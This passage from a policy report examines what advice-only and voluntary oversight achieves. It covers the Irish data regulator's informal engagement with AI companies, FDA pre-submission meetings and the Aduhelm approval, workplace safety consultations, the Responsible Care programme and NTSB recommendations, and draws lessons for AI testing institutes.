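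Osiej and Czarnecki suspect that fear of fines partly explains why some regulators receive few consultation requests. In their experience, Polish managers were reluctant to draw attention to their plans because the authority had become more willing to punish. Finland, with many consultations and few fines, fits this explanation, and so does Germany. Britain doesn't, because its regulator had imposed only three fines but received just ten requests from a country with twelve times Finland's population. Osiej and Czarnecki acknowledge that causation could also run the other way, if consultation prevents the breaches that lead to fines, and that they have too little data to settle the question.

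Poland's experience suggests that the procedure's formality matters too. Its regulator received the first request in October 2018 and gave no advice, because the request had an incorrect power of attorney and lacked some of the required contents. A few other letters were titled as prior consultation requests but contained ordinary questions about particular situations. These organisations wanted the regulator's help, and Article 36 was a cumbersome way to get it.

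### Advice on draft laws

Article 36 also requires governments to consult the regulator about draft laws and regulations that involve personal data. The effect of this advice is easier to trace, because outsiders can compare the text before and after. Ireland's Data Protection Commission commented on 77 proposed measures in 2025.

In one case, the commission advised on a new consumer protection code for financial firms. It objected to firms keeping data for six years on people who had only asked for an insurance quote or started a mortgage application. The final code cut the period to 12 months.

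A group reviewing Irish company law also invited the commission to advise on whether the public register should show company directors' home addresses. In September 2025 the group adopted the commission's view and recommended changing the law so that the register would no longer show the addresses.

In both cases the people drafting the rules did what the commission wanted. But they had no product to launch and no revenue at stake, so their compliance is a poor guide to how a technology company would respond to unwelcome advice.

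### Google delays Bard

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Data Protection Commission is their lead regulator for the whole EU. It mostly deals with their AI plans outside any formal procedure. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this a voluntary, "engagement-driven model" and distinguishes it from formal inquiries. According to the same publication, these engagements covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, and most ended with recommendations.

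"Voluntary" needs some qualification. In 2025 the regulator initiated 200 of its 352 engagements with multinational technology companies, and companies usually respond to a regulator that can fine them.

Google planned to launch its chatbot Bard in the EU in June 2023. Politico reported at the time that the Irish regulator had not yet seen an impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch. Google launched Bard there in July and let users opt out of having their data collected, according to Tech Newsday's *Bard launches in E.U. after addressing privacy concerns* (2023). The regulator also asked Google to carry out a review and meet again in October.

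Google was very unlikely to have been using Article 36, because the file for a formal consultation has to include the impact assessment. The informal talks delayed the product by about a month and led to a new control for users. But in September 2024, after people had been using Bard for more than a year, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether Google should have done an impact assessment before it used Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model behind the chatbot when it reached the EU.

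### Meta pauses and resumes

The regulator's dealings with Meta lasted much longer. In March 2024, Meta told the regulator that it planned to train a large language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The regulator raised concerns and asked Meta to pause, and Meta agreed in June.

The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the law applied to AI training, so that all the national authorities would judge such plans by the same criteria. The board answered in December 2024. Meta sent in revised documents in February 2025, received more recommendations and planned to begin training on 27 May. Six days before that date, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) listed what the company had changed:

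- Meta notified users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them more time to respond.
- The form for objecting became easier to use, and worked inside the apps and in every European country.
- Meta updated its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering both the training data and the model's output.
- It also revised its impact assessment and other legal documents.

The pause lasted about eleven months, more than three times the longest wait that Article 36 normally allows. That is a real setback for a company competing to build better models. The cause is also unusually clear, because the regulator made a specific request and Meta complied. Public evidence about the AI institutes includes nothing comparable.

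Meta kept the main features of its plan, however. It could still use adults' public posts unless they objected, so users still had to notice a message and fill in a form. The changes helped by making it easier to refuse, but Meta would have had far less data if it had been required to ask permission first.

Nothing in the regulator's accounts suggests that this was an Article 36 consultation. They describe "regulatory engagement" and never mention the article, although Meta did supply an impact assessment. If that assessment had recorded a high remaining risk, the law would have required Meta to consult the regulator. More likely, Meta judged its safeguards sufficient and the regulator pressed for better ones anyway. Informal engagement can therefore reach firms that would avoid formal consultation by rating their own risks too low.

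It is less clear how well the new safeguards work. The regulator required Meta to report on them and expected to receive that report in October 2025. In its annual report for that year, the regulator instead gave the deadline as when Meta completed a training run with European data. There was still no public evaluation of the filters meant to protect the people whose posts Meta used.

The talks also gave Meta something that looked like approval. A Brussels news service ran the headline *DPC approves use of users’ public personal data for Meta AI training*. In *Meta Is About to Start AI Training on Public EU User Data*, a commentator for ICLE, a law and economics think tank, inferred only that the regulator did not object. Hamburg's authority evidently didn't consider the matter closed, because it then sent Meta a hearing letter, which invites a company to respond before the authority decides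 whether to act.

The Irish regulator has since stated that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes an earlier warning from the regulator that talking to it gives companies no "carte blanche or advance approval". But the regulator's public statement in May 2025, a few days before the training was due to start, praised "significant measures and improvements" and did not include the disclaimer.

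### Better notices and abandoned plans

The Irish regulator often obtains only modest changes. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the regulator's decisions have involved transparency, and a company can usually fix a privacy notice without changing the product. For example, when the online marketplace Etsy introduced a customer service chatbot in 2025, it added a link to the greeting screen and stated in its privacy policy how long it keeps transcripts.

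The Irish regulator and the AI institutes both reviewed ChatGPT Agent, so we can compare them directly. OpenAI told the regulator about the product in February 2025. Officials read the impact assessment and asked for a demonstration of how the system worked internally. OpenAI then rewrote a help page, added a link to it and put a clearer warning in the app that users should monitor the agent. Around the same time, UK AISI and the US centre, which had no power to fine OpenAI, found serious security flaws in the product and got them fixed.

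The institutes had specialists who spent weeks attacking the system, and OpenAI wanted to know what they found. This suggests that the power to ban a product is of limited use for finding faults in it. It doesn't make the Irish regulator worse at its job, because the regulator was looking for different problems.

A regulator's powers seem to matter more when its advice conflicts with the company's plans. LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission in March 2025 that it wanted to train AI models on its European members' data from early November. The *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) describes detailed scrutiny of the company's documents before that date. LinkedIn ended up using fewer kinds of data from a shorter period, took more care to exclude users under 18, and filtered out some sensitive material, such as posts in trade union groups. AI developers generally want more data,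 so LinkedIn gave up something valuable.

The companies also knew that the regulator could take them to court if they refused. In the summer of 2024 the Data Protection Commission took X to court over the use of Europeans' data to train its chatbot Grok, and in August X agreed to suspend that use. The Commission opened a formal inquiry in 2025. Its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) describes its methods as ranging from recommending a pause to seeking court orders.

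Some find the threat unconvincing. According to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024), other European authorities overruled the Irish regulator in 2023 and ordered it to act more strongly against several platforms, including by imposing a €1.2 billion fine on Meta that it had resisted. More than half of its decisions against big technology companies had taken over four years. Still, it has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, including €530 million on TikTok in 2025. A developer might reasonably doubt that a fine would come soon, but a court order can stop a project within weeks.

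Almost all the evidence about these talks comes from the regulator, which has reasons to present them as a success. In its entry form for an international innovation award, the regulator counted 97 recommendations to companies including Google, Apple, OpenAI and Meta, but did not say how many the companies rejected. The companies write the follow-up reports. Meta had to write one about using face recognition to catch scam adverts that feature celebrities, and mentioned positive feedback from some of the celebrities and their teams.

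The biggest concession so far came in December 2026. Several technology companies had planned to train models on material that AI agents and similar tools extract from users' emails and direct messages. This would have exposed the users' friends and colleagues, most of whom would never have known. The Data Protection Commission told the companies that such training would break the law, and they committed not to do it, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026).

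This is a much bigger change than a better privacy notice, because the companies gave up a large and valuable source of data before they had started to use it. By then, the regulator had moved from advising the companies to telling them what the law forbade. It did not name them, so for now their users have to rely on the regulator to check that they keep the promise.

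## Do FDA pre-submission meetings raise the standard of evidence?

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new drug or a risky medical device in the United States, whereas technology companies can usually launch a product in Europe without a data protection authority's permission. Drug and device companies can ask the FDA for advice before they apply, and this advice probably improves many studies. But in one notorious case, FDA officials spent a year helping a company argue for a drug that the agency's own statisticians considered unproven.

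### How a pre-submission works

Makers of medical devices ask the FDA for advice through the Q-Submission programme, described in the agency's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025). The company sends a "Pre-Submission" that describes the device and its purpose and lists the company's questions. The programme is voluntary, and a company that dislikes the FDA's answers doesn't have to apply.

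The FDA recommends that companies raise no more than three or four substantial topics and seven to ten questions in all. Officials will comment on a proposed study, but they won't design one, review the results in advance or predict whether the application will succeed.

FDA staff check within 15 days that the request is complete and send written feedback within 70 days. If the company also wants a meeting, it gets the feedback at least five days beforehand. The meeting normally lasts an hour. The company then has 15 days to draft the minutes, which the FDA can correct. If the two sides still disagree about what happened, the official record notes the disagreement. Having the company draft the minutes saves the agency work, but the first account of what officials agreed to then comes from the party that benefits from their agreement.

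The advice doesn't bind either side. A company can decline to follow it, though its later application should explain why. The FDA can reject an application even if the company followed all of its advice, because the results may be poor or raise new questions. The FDA intends to stand by its advice unless something important changes, such as the device's purpose or the science. But officials comment only on what the company asks about, so their silence on another subject doesn't mean they are satisfied with it.

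### An invented example

Suppose a small company has developed AI software that looks for early lung cancer in chest scans. It plans to test the software on 400 archived scans from one hospital and count an answer as correct if it matches what the hospital's radiologists wrote at the time. The company asks the FDA whether this study would be adequate to support an application.

The FDA replies that the software may work only with that hospital's scanners, and that the radiologists may have missed some of the cancers the software is supposed to find. Officials suggest using six hospitals and checking patients' later records to establish who had cancer. At the meeting, the company says it can afford only three hospitals, and the officials reply that three may be enough if their scanners differ. The company can't expect an opinion on a new analysis it brings to the meeting, because staff need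 time to review it first.

If the company follows this advice, the FDA and doctors will know much more about whether the software works. The better study might show that the software misses too many tumours, and the FDA could then refuse the application. The consultation would have protected patients, even though the company would have paid for a larger study and had no product to sell.

The same meeting could also lead to less evidence. One of the FDA's sample questions asks whether officials agree that a device is likely not to need clinical data, and staff have to follow "least burdensome" principles when they give advice. This is often sensible, since a redundant trial wastes money and delays a useful product, but it means that the meetings help companies find out how little evidence the FDA will accept. A newcomer with a weak plan will probably find that it needs more evidence than it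 intended to collect, while an experienced company may be able to negotiate a lower requirement.

### Do the meetings work?

Companies want the advice. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts 4,502 Pre-Submissions in the year to September 2025, up from 3,383 five years earlier. The FDA gets about as many requests in two weeks as the eight European countries in Osiej and Czarnecki's survey received in two and a half years. The procedures differ, but much of the gap must come from the FDA's control over access to the market. An American device company has to deal with the agency eventually, so it benefits from learning early what officials want.

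The FDA also answered 99% of the Pre-Submissions from fiscal 2024 on time, against a target of 80%, and the preliminary figure for fiscal 2025 is 97%. The target is part of a deal in which the industry pays fees and the FDA commits to deadlines, and meeting it can allow the agency to collect additional fees. The FDA therefore has a financial reason to give advice quickly, whether or not the advice is good.

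The FDA expects early advice to shorten reviews. But as the number of Pre-Submissions grew, the average time to a decision for devices that resemble one already on sale rose from 127 days for applications made in fiscal 2023 to 139 days for those made in 2024. Reviews might have taken longer still without the advice, so this is only weak evidence against the FDA's expectation.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA V 'Program' First-Cycle Approval Rates Significantly Higher For All Applications* reported an improvement under a drug review programme that the FDA introduced in 2012. "First-cycle" approval means that the company didn't have to fix and resubmit its application. The programme added scheduled discussions between reviewers and companies, but it also gave reviewers about two more months, so the improvement can't all be credited to the discussions. According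 to preliminary figures, the FDA approved 76% of priority drug applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal 2024 in the first cycle. These rates cover all companies, so they don't show what difference a meeting made.

Comparing companies that had meetings with companies that didn't could also mislead, because of the selection effect. Suppose that 100 experienced companies and 100 newcomers apply, and that meetings make no difference at all. The FDA approves 80% of the experienced companies' products and 40% of the newcomers'. If 90 of the experienced companies and 30 of the newcomers ask for a meeting, the results look like this:

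| Invented example | Companies | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a meeting | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Had no meeting | 80 | 36 | 45% |

The meetings appear to raise the approval rate by 25 percentage points, although they had no effect on it. The bias can also make meetings look less effective than they are, because a company with a troubled product has more to discuss and so more reason to request a meeting.

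A more convincing study would compare each company's plans before and after it got advice. The FDA holds most of the necessary documents, but it relies on companies to mention their earlier Pre-Submissions when they apply, and companies that ignored the advice have the least reason to do so. The FDA warns that if a company doesn't mention a Pre-Submission, the agency's records won't link it to the application, and any analysis of how well the programme works may leave the device out.

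Even if meetings raise approval rates, patients may be no safer. The company might have run a better trial, or it might have learned to present the same trial more persuasively. Officials who helped plan an application may also find it harder to reject.

### Aduhelm

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is a drug that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an independent committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. At a conference two months later, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, according to the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022).

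Drug companies have their own system of meetings with the FDA, which sorts them into types A, B, C, D and INTERACT. Types A and B are for particular situations, such as a stalled project or a new application. Biogen asked for a Type C meeting, which can cover almost anything. In June 2019 Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the trial data together, although the FDA's minutes described the data as "incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant".

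Over the next year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges. Biogen kept the notes of their working group, and nobody officially recorded at least 66 of the other calls and exchanges. An FDA statistician concluded in September 2019 that the evidence of effectiveness was not good enough. After the statistics team raised concerns about the analyses, it was no longer invited to the working group.

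The FDA then had to brief an advisory committee of outside experts. It normally writes a separate document from the company's for such a meeting, but this time it wrote one jointly with Biogen. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff drafted a paragraph for the agency's response, then asked Biogen to put it in the company's section. The statistics team saw a draft only two or three days before its comments were due.

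None of the 11 outside experts on the advisory committee recommended approval in November 2020, and in April 2021 a council of the FDA's own experts also viewed the drug unfavourably. Three weeks later, officials told Biogen that they were considering "accelerated approval", which allows a drug onto the market because of an indirect sign that it is likely to help patients. In this case, the sign was that the drug removed amyloid. Dunn had told the advisory committee that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way, and the agency didn't consult the committee again. The director of its biostatistics office dissented, but the FDA approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021.

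The FDA even proposed approving Biogen's drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, which the trials couldn't support because the company had tested it only on people in the early stages. Some Biogen staff worried about this, but an internal document recorded "NO plan to push back". After doctors complained, Biogen asked the FDA to narrow the label, and the agency did so a month after approval.

### Was this capture?

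The campaign group Public Citizen (2020) had complained of "unprecedented close collaboration" months before the approval, and its letters led the FDA to review its own conduct. The review concluded that the early contacts with Biogen were appropriate, though some went beyond the norm, and that the joint briefing document was a mistake. When the House committees published their findings in December 2022, the FDA replied that it was "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" and that it would keep doing so. Biogen also stood by its actions, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022).

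The FDA's defence has some merit. No existing drug slowed Alzheimer's, and Dunn thought one of the two trials might be "a home run". Officials also had early results from other drugs that linked removing amyloid to a benefit for patients. In 2022 one of these, lecanemab, slowed patients' decline in a trial with 1,795 participants, although another amyloid drug, gantenerumab, failed in two trials. So the officials may have been partly right about amyloid. But lecanemab's success neither shows that Aduhelm worked nor excuses shutting out the statisticians.

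The case should not be treated as typical of FDA meetings. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns about three, including Aduhelm. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its own reviewers or outside advisers. According to BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025), the inspector general found no malfeasance or systemic problems.

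Still, Aduhelm is good evidence that an adviser can come to serve a company's interests without anyone taking a bribe. The officials judging the drug had the power to refuse it, but they wanted a treatment for a terrible disease and had spent a year helping Biogen build its case.

The advisory committee had no such power, and its advice did not stop the approval, but it had given that advice in public. Three members resigned in protest, several large hospitals declined to give the drug, and in April 2022 Medicare, the government insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had hoped for as much as $18 billion a year from Aduhelm, at an initial price of $56,000 per patient. It earned $3 million from the drug in 2021 and dismantled most of its sales operation the following year. By January 2025 Aduhelm was off the market. The committee was only partly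 responsible for this, but hospitals and insurers knew from its vote that independent experts had seen the evidence and rejected it.

The FDA's official file on Aduhelm listed only 13 meetings with Biogen, while Congress had found at least 40, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*. The agency has since agreed to document its meetings with companies properly, and in May 2026 the inspector general accepted that it had done so. But the FDA rejected a second recommendation, to define when its internal council must advise on an accelerated approval, which would have limited officials' discretion.

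Aduhelm's approval gave Biogen until 2030 to report on a trial to confirm whether the drug helped patients. Congress's 2022 changes to the law included a requirement that companies start such a trial before they get accelerated approval, according to AJMC (2025).

### What the power to refuse adds

The invented lung cancer software shows why the FDA's later decision matters so much. Suppose the company would earn $20 million from selling the software, the original study costs $1 million, and the better one costs $3 million. The table shows the company's expected profit, which is $20 million times the chance that the FDA allows the sale, minus the cost of the study.

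| Situation (invented numbers) | Chance of selling after the original study | Chance after the better study | Expected profit, original study | Expected profit, better study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator often refuses weak evidence | 40% | 85% | $7m | $14m |
| Regulator usually approves anyway | 80% | 85% | $15m | $14m |
| Adviser cannot refuse | 100% | 100% | $19m | $17m |

The better study costs an extra $2 million, so the company profits from it only if it raises the chance of approval by more than ten percentage points. In the second row, the regulator has the same legal power as in the first but seldom uses it, so the company is better off ignoring the advice. A few approvals like Aduhelm's could weaken the incentive to follow the FDA's advice if other companies concluded that the agency would accept disappointing trials.

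In the last row, the company can sell the software whatever the adviser thinks. It might still pay for the better study, but only if the extra sales to hospitals and the avoided lawsuits were worth at least $2 million. An AI developer that consults UK AISI is in this position.

The FDA's power to refuse approval also makes its advice more useful to companies. When officials say that three hospitals may be enough, the company learns what the agency will probably accept and can plan and raise money accordingly. For some devices, approval also gives the company protection in court. UK AISI can tell a developer that a safeguard is weak, but it can't promise that fixing the safeguard will get the model approved, because the developer doesn't need approval.

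AI institutes would need no new powers to copy the FDA's practice of advising companies before they start testing. The FDA has found that its advice works best at that stage, when the plan is still easy to change. Government testers often receive an AI model shortly before its release. If they also commented on the developer's own test plans months earlier, the developer could follow their advice much more easily.

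## What have advice-only and voluntary safety programmes achieved in other industries?

Workplace safety, chemical pollution and transport offer better evidence than the FDA does of what advice alone achieves. Researchers there can count injuries, toxic releases or crashes, and can sometimes compare firms that took advice with thousands that didn't. The results range from encouraging to poor.

### Inspectors and consultants in Washington State

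Washington State's Division of Occupational Safety and Health has inspectors, who can cite employers for breaking safety rules, and consultants, who help employers, usually at the employer's request. A consultation may cover a firm's whole safety programme or one narrow problem, and it doesn't always include a visit.

*Workplace health and safety regulations* (Baggs, Silverstein and Foley, 2003) was an early comparison of workers' compensation claims after inspections and after consultations. Washington State researchers have repeated the comparison most years since. The latest, *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025), covers 17,999 businesses, of which 427 had an inspection and 101 had a consultation in the year to June 2022. It measures how the rate of compensable claims changed from that year to the next, adjusting for each business's size and its claims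 in the two years before the visit.

One year's results can mislead when so few firms have a consultation, so the averages are more useful. "Fixed sites" are workplaces such as factories and shops, and "mobile work" includes construction and transport.

| Average change in claims rate the following year | No contact | Inspection | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites, latest five years | −1.2% | −21.8% | −21.3% |
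| Fixed sites, all studies since 1999 | −2.8% | −15.2% | −12.6% |
| Mobile work, latest five years | −3.1% | −6.8% | +13.8% |
| Mobile work, all studies since 1999 | −3.1% | −9.4% | +1.0% |

At fixed sites, injuries fell almost as much after advice as after enforcement. In mobile work, injuries did not fall after advice, although the latest year's figure for those firms comes from only 42 consultations.

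Consultants may be especially useful where no rule exists. Washington has no specific regulation on the hazards that cause strains and similar injuries. When Foley left those injuries out, the five-year fall after fixed-site consultations shrank from 21.3% to 10.7%, while the fall after inspections hardly changed. Much of the benefit of consultation therefore seems to have come from reducing strains, where inspectors had less to enforce. This is mildly good news for AI institutes, which also advise on dangers that few laws cover.

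But these comparisons probably overstate the effects of both inspections and consultations. Suppose a firm normally has four injuries a year, has eight in one unlucky year and calls in a consultant. If it has four again the next year, its injuries have halved even if the consultant made no difference. Foley's adjustment for earlier claims doesn't remove this problem, because the bad year may be the year of the visit itself. The estimates for inspections have a similar bias. Firms that Washington targeted for inspection had claims rates about 2.5 times the state average, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Effectiveness of targeted OHS labour inspections*, so they had more room to improve.

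Employers who ask for advice may also have already decided to make their workplaces safer. The consultants work for the same division as the inspectors, so their clients know that someone could enforce the rules. Fear of inspectors probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The share of business locations inspected fell from 10% in 2009–12 to 5% in 2020–23, and over roughly the same period the improvement after fixed-site consultations grew.

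The state's researchers have expressed varying confidence in advice. Foley and three colleagues pooled the data for 1999 to 2008. Their conference abstract, *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, reports a significant benefit from enforcement but says only that similar results after consultations "may also exist". *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities*, by the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, describes the same pooled study as strong evidence for both. Because the department runs the programme and employs Foley, and its method can evaluate only about 15% of all visits, the abstract's more cautious conclusion seems more reliable.

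### Inspections chosen at random

California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, so researchers could avoid mistaking a natural recovery from an unusually bad year for an effect of inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs.

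Levine (2012) told a House subcommittee that randomised trials were the "gold standard". The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw but not selected, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

The same team later studied a federal programme that used a true lottery to select workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces, mostly factories, warehouses and nursing homes, in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces that inspectors visited, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not selected within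 three years, which would have made the measured difference smaller.

The estimated benefit of an inspection is around 20% in Washington's recent figures, 9% in California and 4% in the federal lottery. The programmes and types of firm differ, but fairer comparisons probably explain some of the decline. Neither randomised study tested consultations. If a fair test reduced the apparent benefit of consultations as much, they would still prevent injuries, but only a few in every hundred.

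Inspections have firmer evidence behind them. According to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, a 2016 review by Tompa and colleagues found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries. A more recent review, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, includes 31 publications from Europe and North America.

Levine also warned Congress about the federal Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates far below their industry average. Firms need a below-average rate to join and to stay in, so this would be true even if membership achieved nothing. He gave the example of 100 average firms that adopt the programs' methods, assuming that the methods don't work. Two years later, some firms have fewer injuries by luck, and only those may join. The members then appear safer than other firms and appear to have improved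 since adopting the methods.

### Responsible Care

American chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. By 1990, only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but didn't state how far pollution should fall. Companies graded their own progress, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for failing to comply.

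King and Lenox used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Programme members were dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business and improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, so a member could have advertised large cuts while falling behind its competitors.

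The finding that members did worse was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But few companies joined or left during the study, so that test had little data for estimating the effect of membership. The companies that joined might also have been those that found pollution hardest to cut.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this selection effect in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons for a company to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If Responsible Care worked, pollution at the Louisiana plant should fall faster than at similar plants whose owners stayed out.

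The programme did not appear to reduce air pollution per employee, with estimates of its effect ranging from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In some versions of the analysis, members polluted 7 to 9% more than they would have without the programme, which cancelled out more than a year of the average plant's progress.

The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant doesn't make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, although companies do share technology. The number of employees is also a rough measure of how much a plant produces. But two research teams used different methods, and neither found that members cut their pollution faster.

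Neither team measured accidents, which King and Lenox considered too rare to be informative. Responsible Care may therefore have made another Bhopal less likely without reducing everyday pollution. The results are also weak evidence about the programme since 2002, when outside certification of members' reports became mandatory.

Responsible Care is more like AI developers' voluntary commitments than like UK AISI, which sends experts to look for faults. King and Lenox thought membership could still act as a "smoke screen", because a company facing claims of environmental damage could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

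They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies run. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose work they cite, judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". The institute also dealt with only a few companies, which hardly competed with each other.

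### When firms keep their promises

The Environmental Protection Agency invited American industrial facilities to commit to policing themselves. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which facilities kept that commitment, using a sample of facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep it if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Both findings fit the theory of responsive regulation.

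Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were much less likely to follow through. An earlier paper by the same researchers found a similar divide, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). On average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence for this came from those with clean records. The rest showed no sign of improvement.

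The facilities chose whether to commit, so those with clean records might have improved anyway. Regulators scrutinised these facilities less after they committed, which is a form of cover, though perhaps a deserved one. Regulators do not seem to have relaxed their scrutiny of facilities with poor records, which they could identify from each facility's compliance history. Nobody keeps a comparable record of which advice an AI developer has followed.

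### The NTSB

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the best case for advice without enforcement. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, as well as major rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents. It publishes its findings and sends recommendations to whoever can fix the problem, such as a regulator, manufacturer, airline or trade union. In 2025 it adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 new recommendations, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

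The board can usually be very specific about what went wrong. In January 2024 part of the fuselage blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight, and investigators established that four bolts were missing when the aircraft was delivered. After a seaplane crashed in Washington State in September 2022, killing all ten people on board, investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control system unscrew. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart that component. The board accepted this change in April 2026, more than three years after the crash.

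The NTSB tracks each recommendation until it closes the file as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". In 2025 it closed 67 as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, a success rate of 88%. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gave a rate of almost 82% for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967.

These rates are high for a body that cannot fine anyone, but they are easy to overrate. The NTSB itself decides which responses are acceptable. Recommendations usually stay open for several years, and they don't count for or against the recipient until they are closed. The rates also don't show how many accidents the advice prevented. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy acknowledged in the annual report that the board's full impact is hard to quantify, because success means that something didn't happen.

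Acceptance also depends heavily on who receives the advice. A journalism centre found that the federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, Trains.com reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

Railways also provide the best-known example of safety advice going unheeded for decades. In 1970, after a head-on collision in Connecticut, the NTSB began calling for automatic train control, which stops a train if the driver misses a signal. Regulators long considered such systems too expensive for the number of lives they would save. It took a law to put the advice into practice. Congress required the systems in 2008, weeks after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

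The NTSB can put some pressure on officials who reject its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days, and *Title 49* of the U.S. Code also requires the board to send Congress a yearly list of recommendations to the Secretary or the Coast Guard that it closed after an unacceptable response, with any explanation from either side. A Secretary who rejects advice must therefore expect legislators to read about it, possibly after another crash.

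In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB's response shows both the influence and the limits of this pressure. The board issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The board's final report in January 2026 made 50 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and the army, including one to suspend the practice of letting pilots near the airport keep clear of other aircraft by sight.

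Six months later, Homendy insisted that all 50 recommendations had to be implemented to prevent another such accident, and by then she was asking Congress to impose them (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026). The Senate and the House had passed different bills but had not yet agreed on one (Aero Corner, *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*). Even an adviser as respected as the NTSB had to turn to lawmakers when its advice became expensive or complicated.

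### What AI testing lacks

All of these industries had some measure of harm. Washington has compensation claims, chemical plants must report their toxic emissions, and aircraft crashes are hard to hide. AI has no public count of failures from which to calculate a rate, although American developers must now report security incidents to the government. The NTSB also learns mostly from past accidents, whereas AI testers are supposed to prevent some disasters that have never happened. They will therefore often be asking a developer to pay for protection against something the testers can't prove would occur.

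Researchers also had many similar firms to compare. Foley studied almost 18,000 businesses, while a study of frontier AI would cover perhaps half a dozen developers, each with different products. With so few developers, it is harder to measure whether advice works, but the advice isn't less effective for that reason. The nuclear institute benefited from having few members. There are also few AI developers, but they compete fiercely, so a company that delays a model to follow advice may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

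Publishing its findings helped the NTSB, but the chemical industry's record suggests that publicity is not enough. Each plant's emissions were public throughout the years King and Lenox studied, yet members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than their competitors. American AI testing gets even less publicity now that the US centre's reports have been halted.

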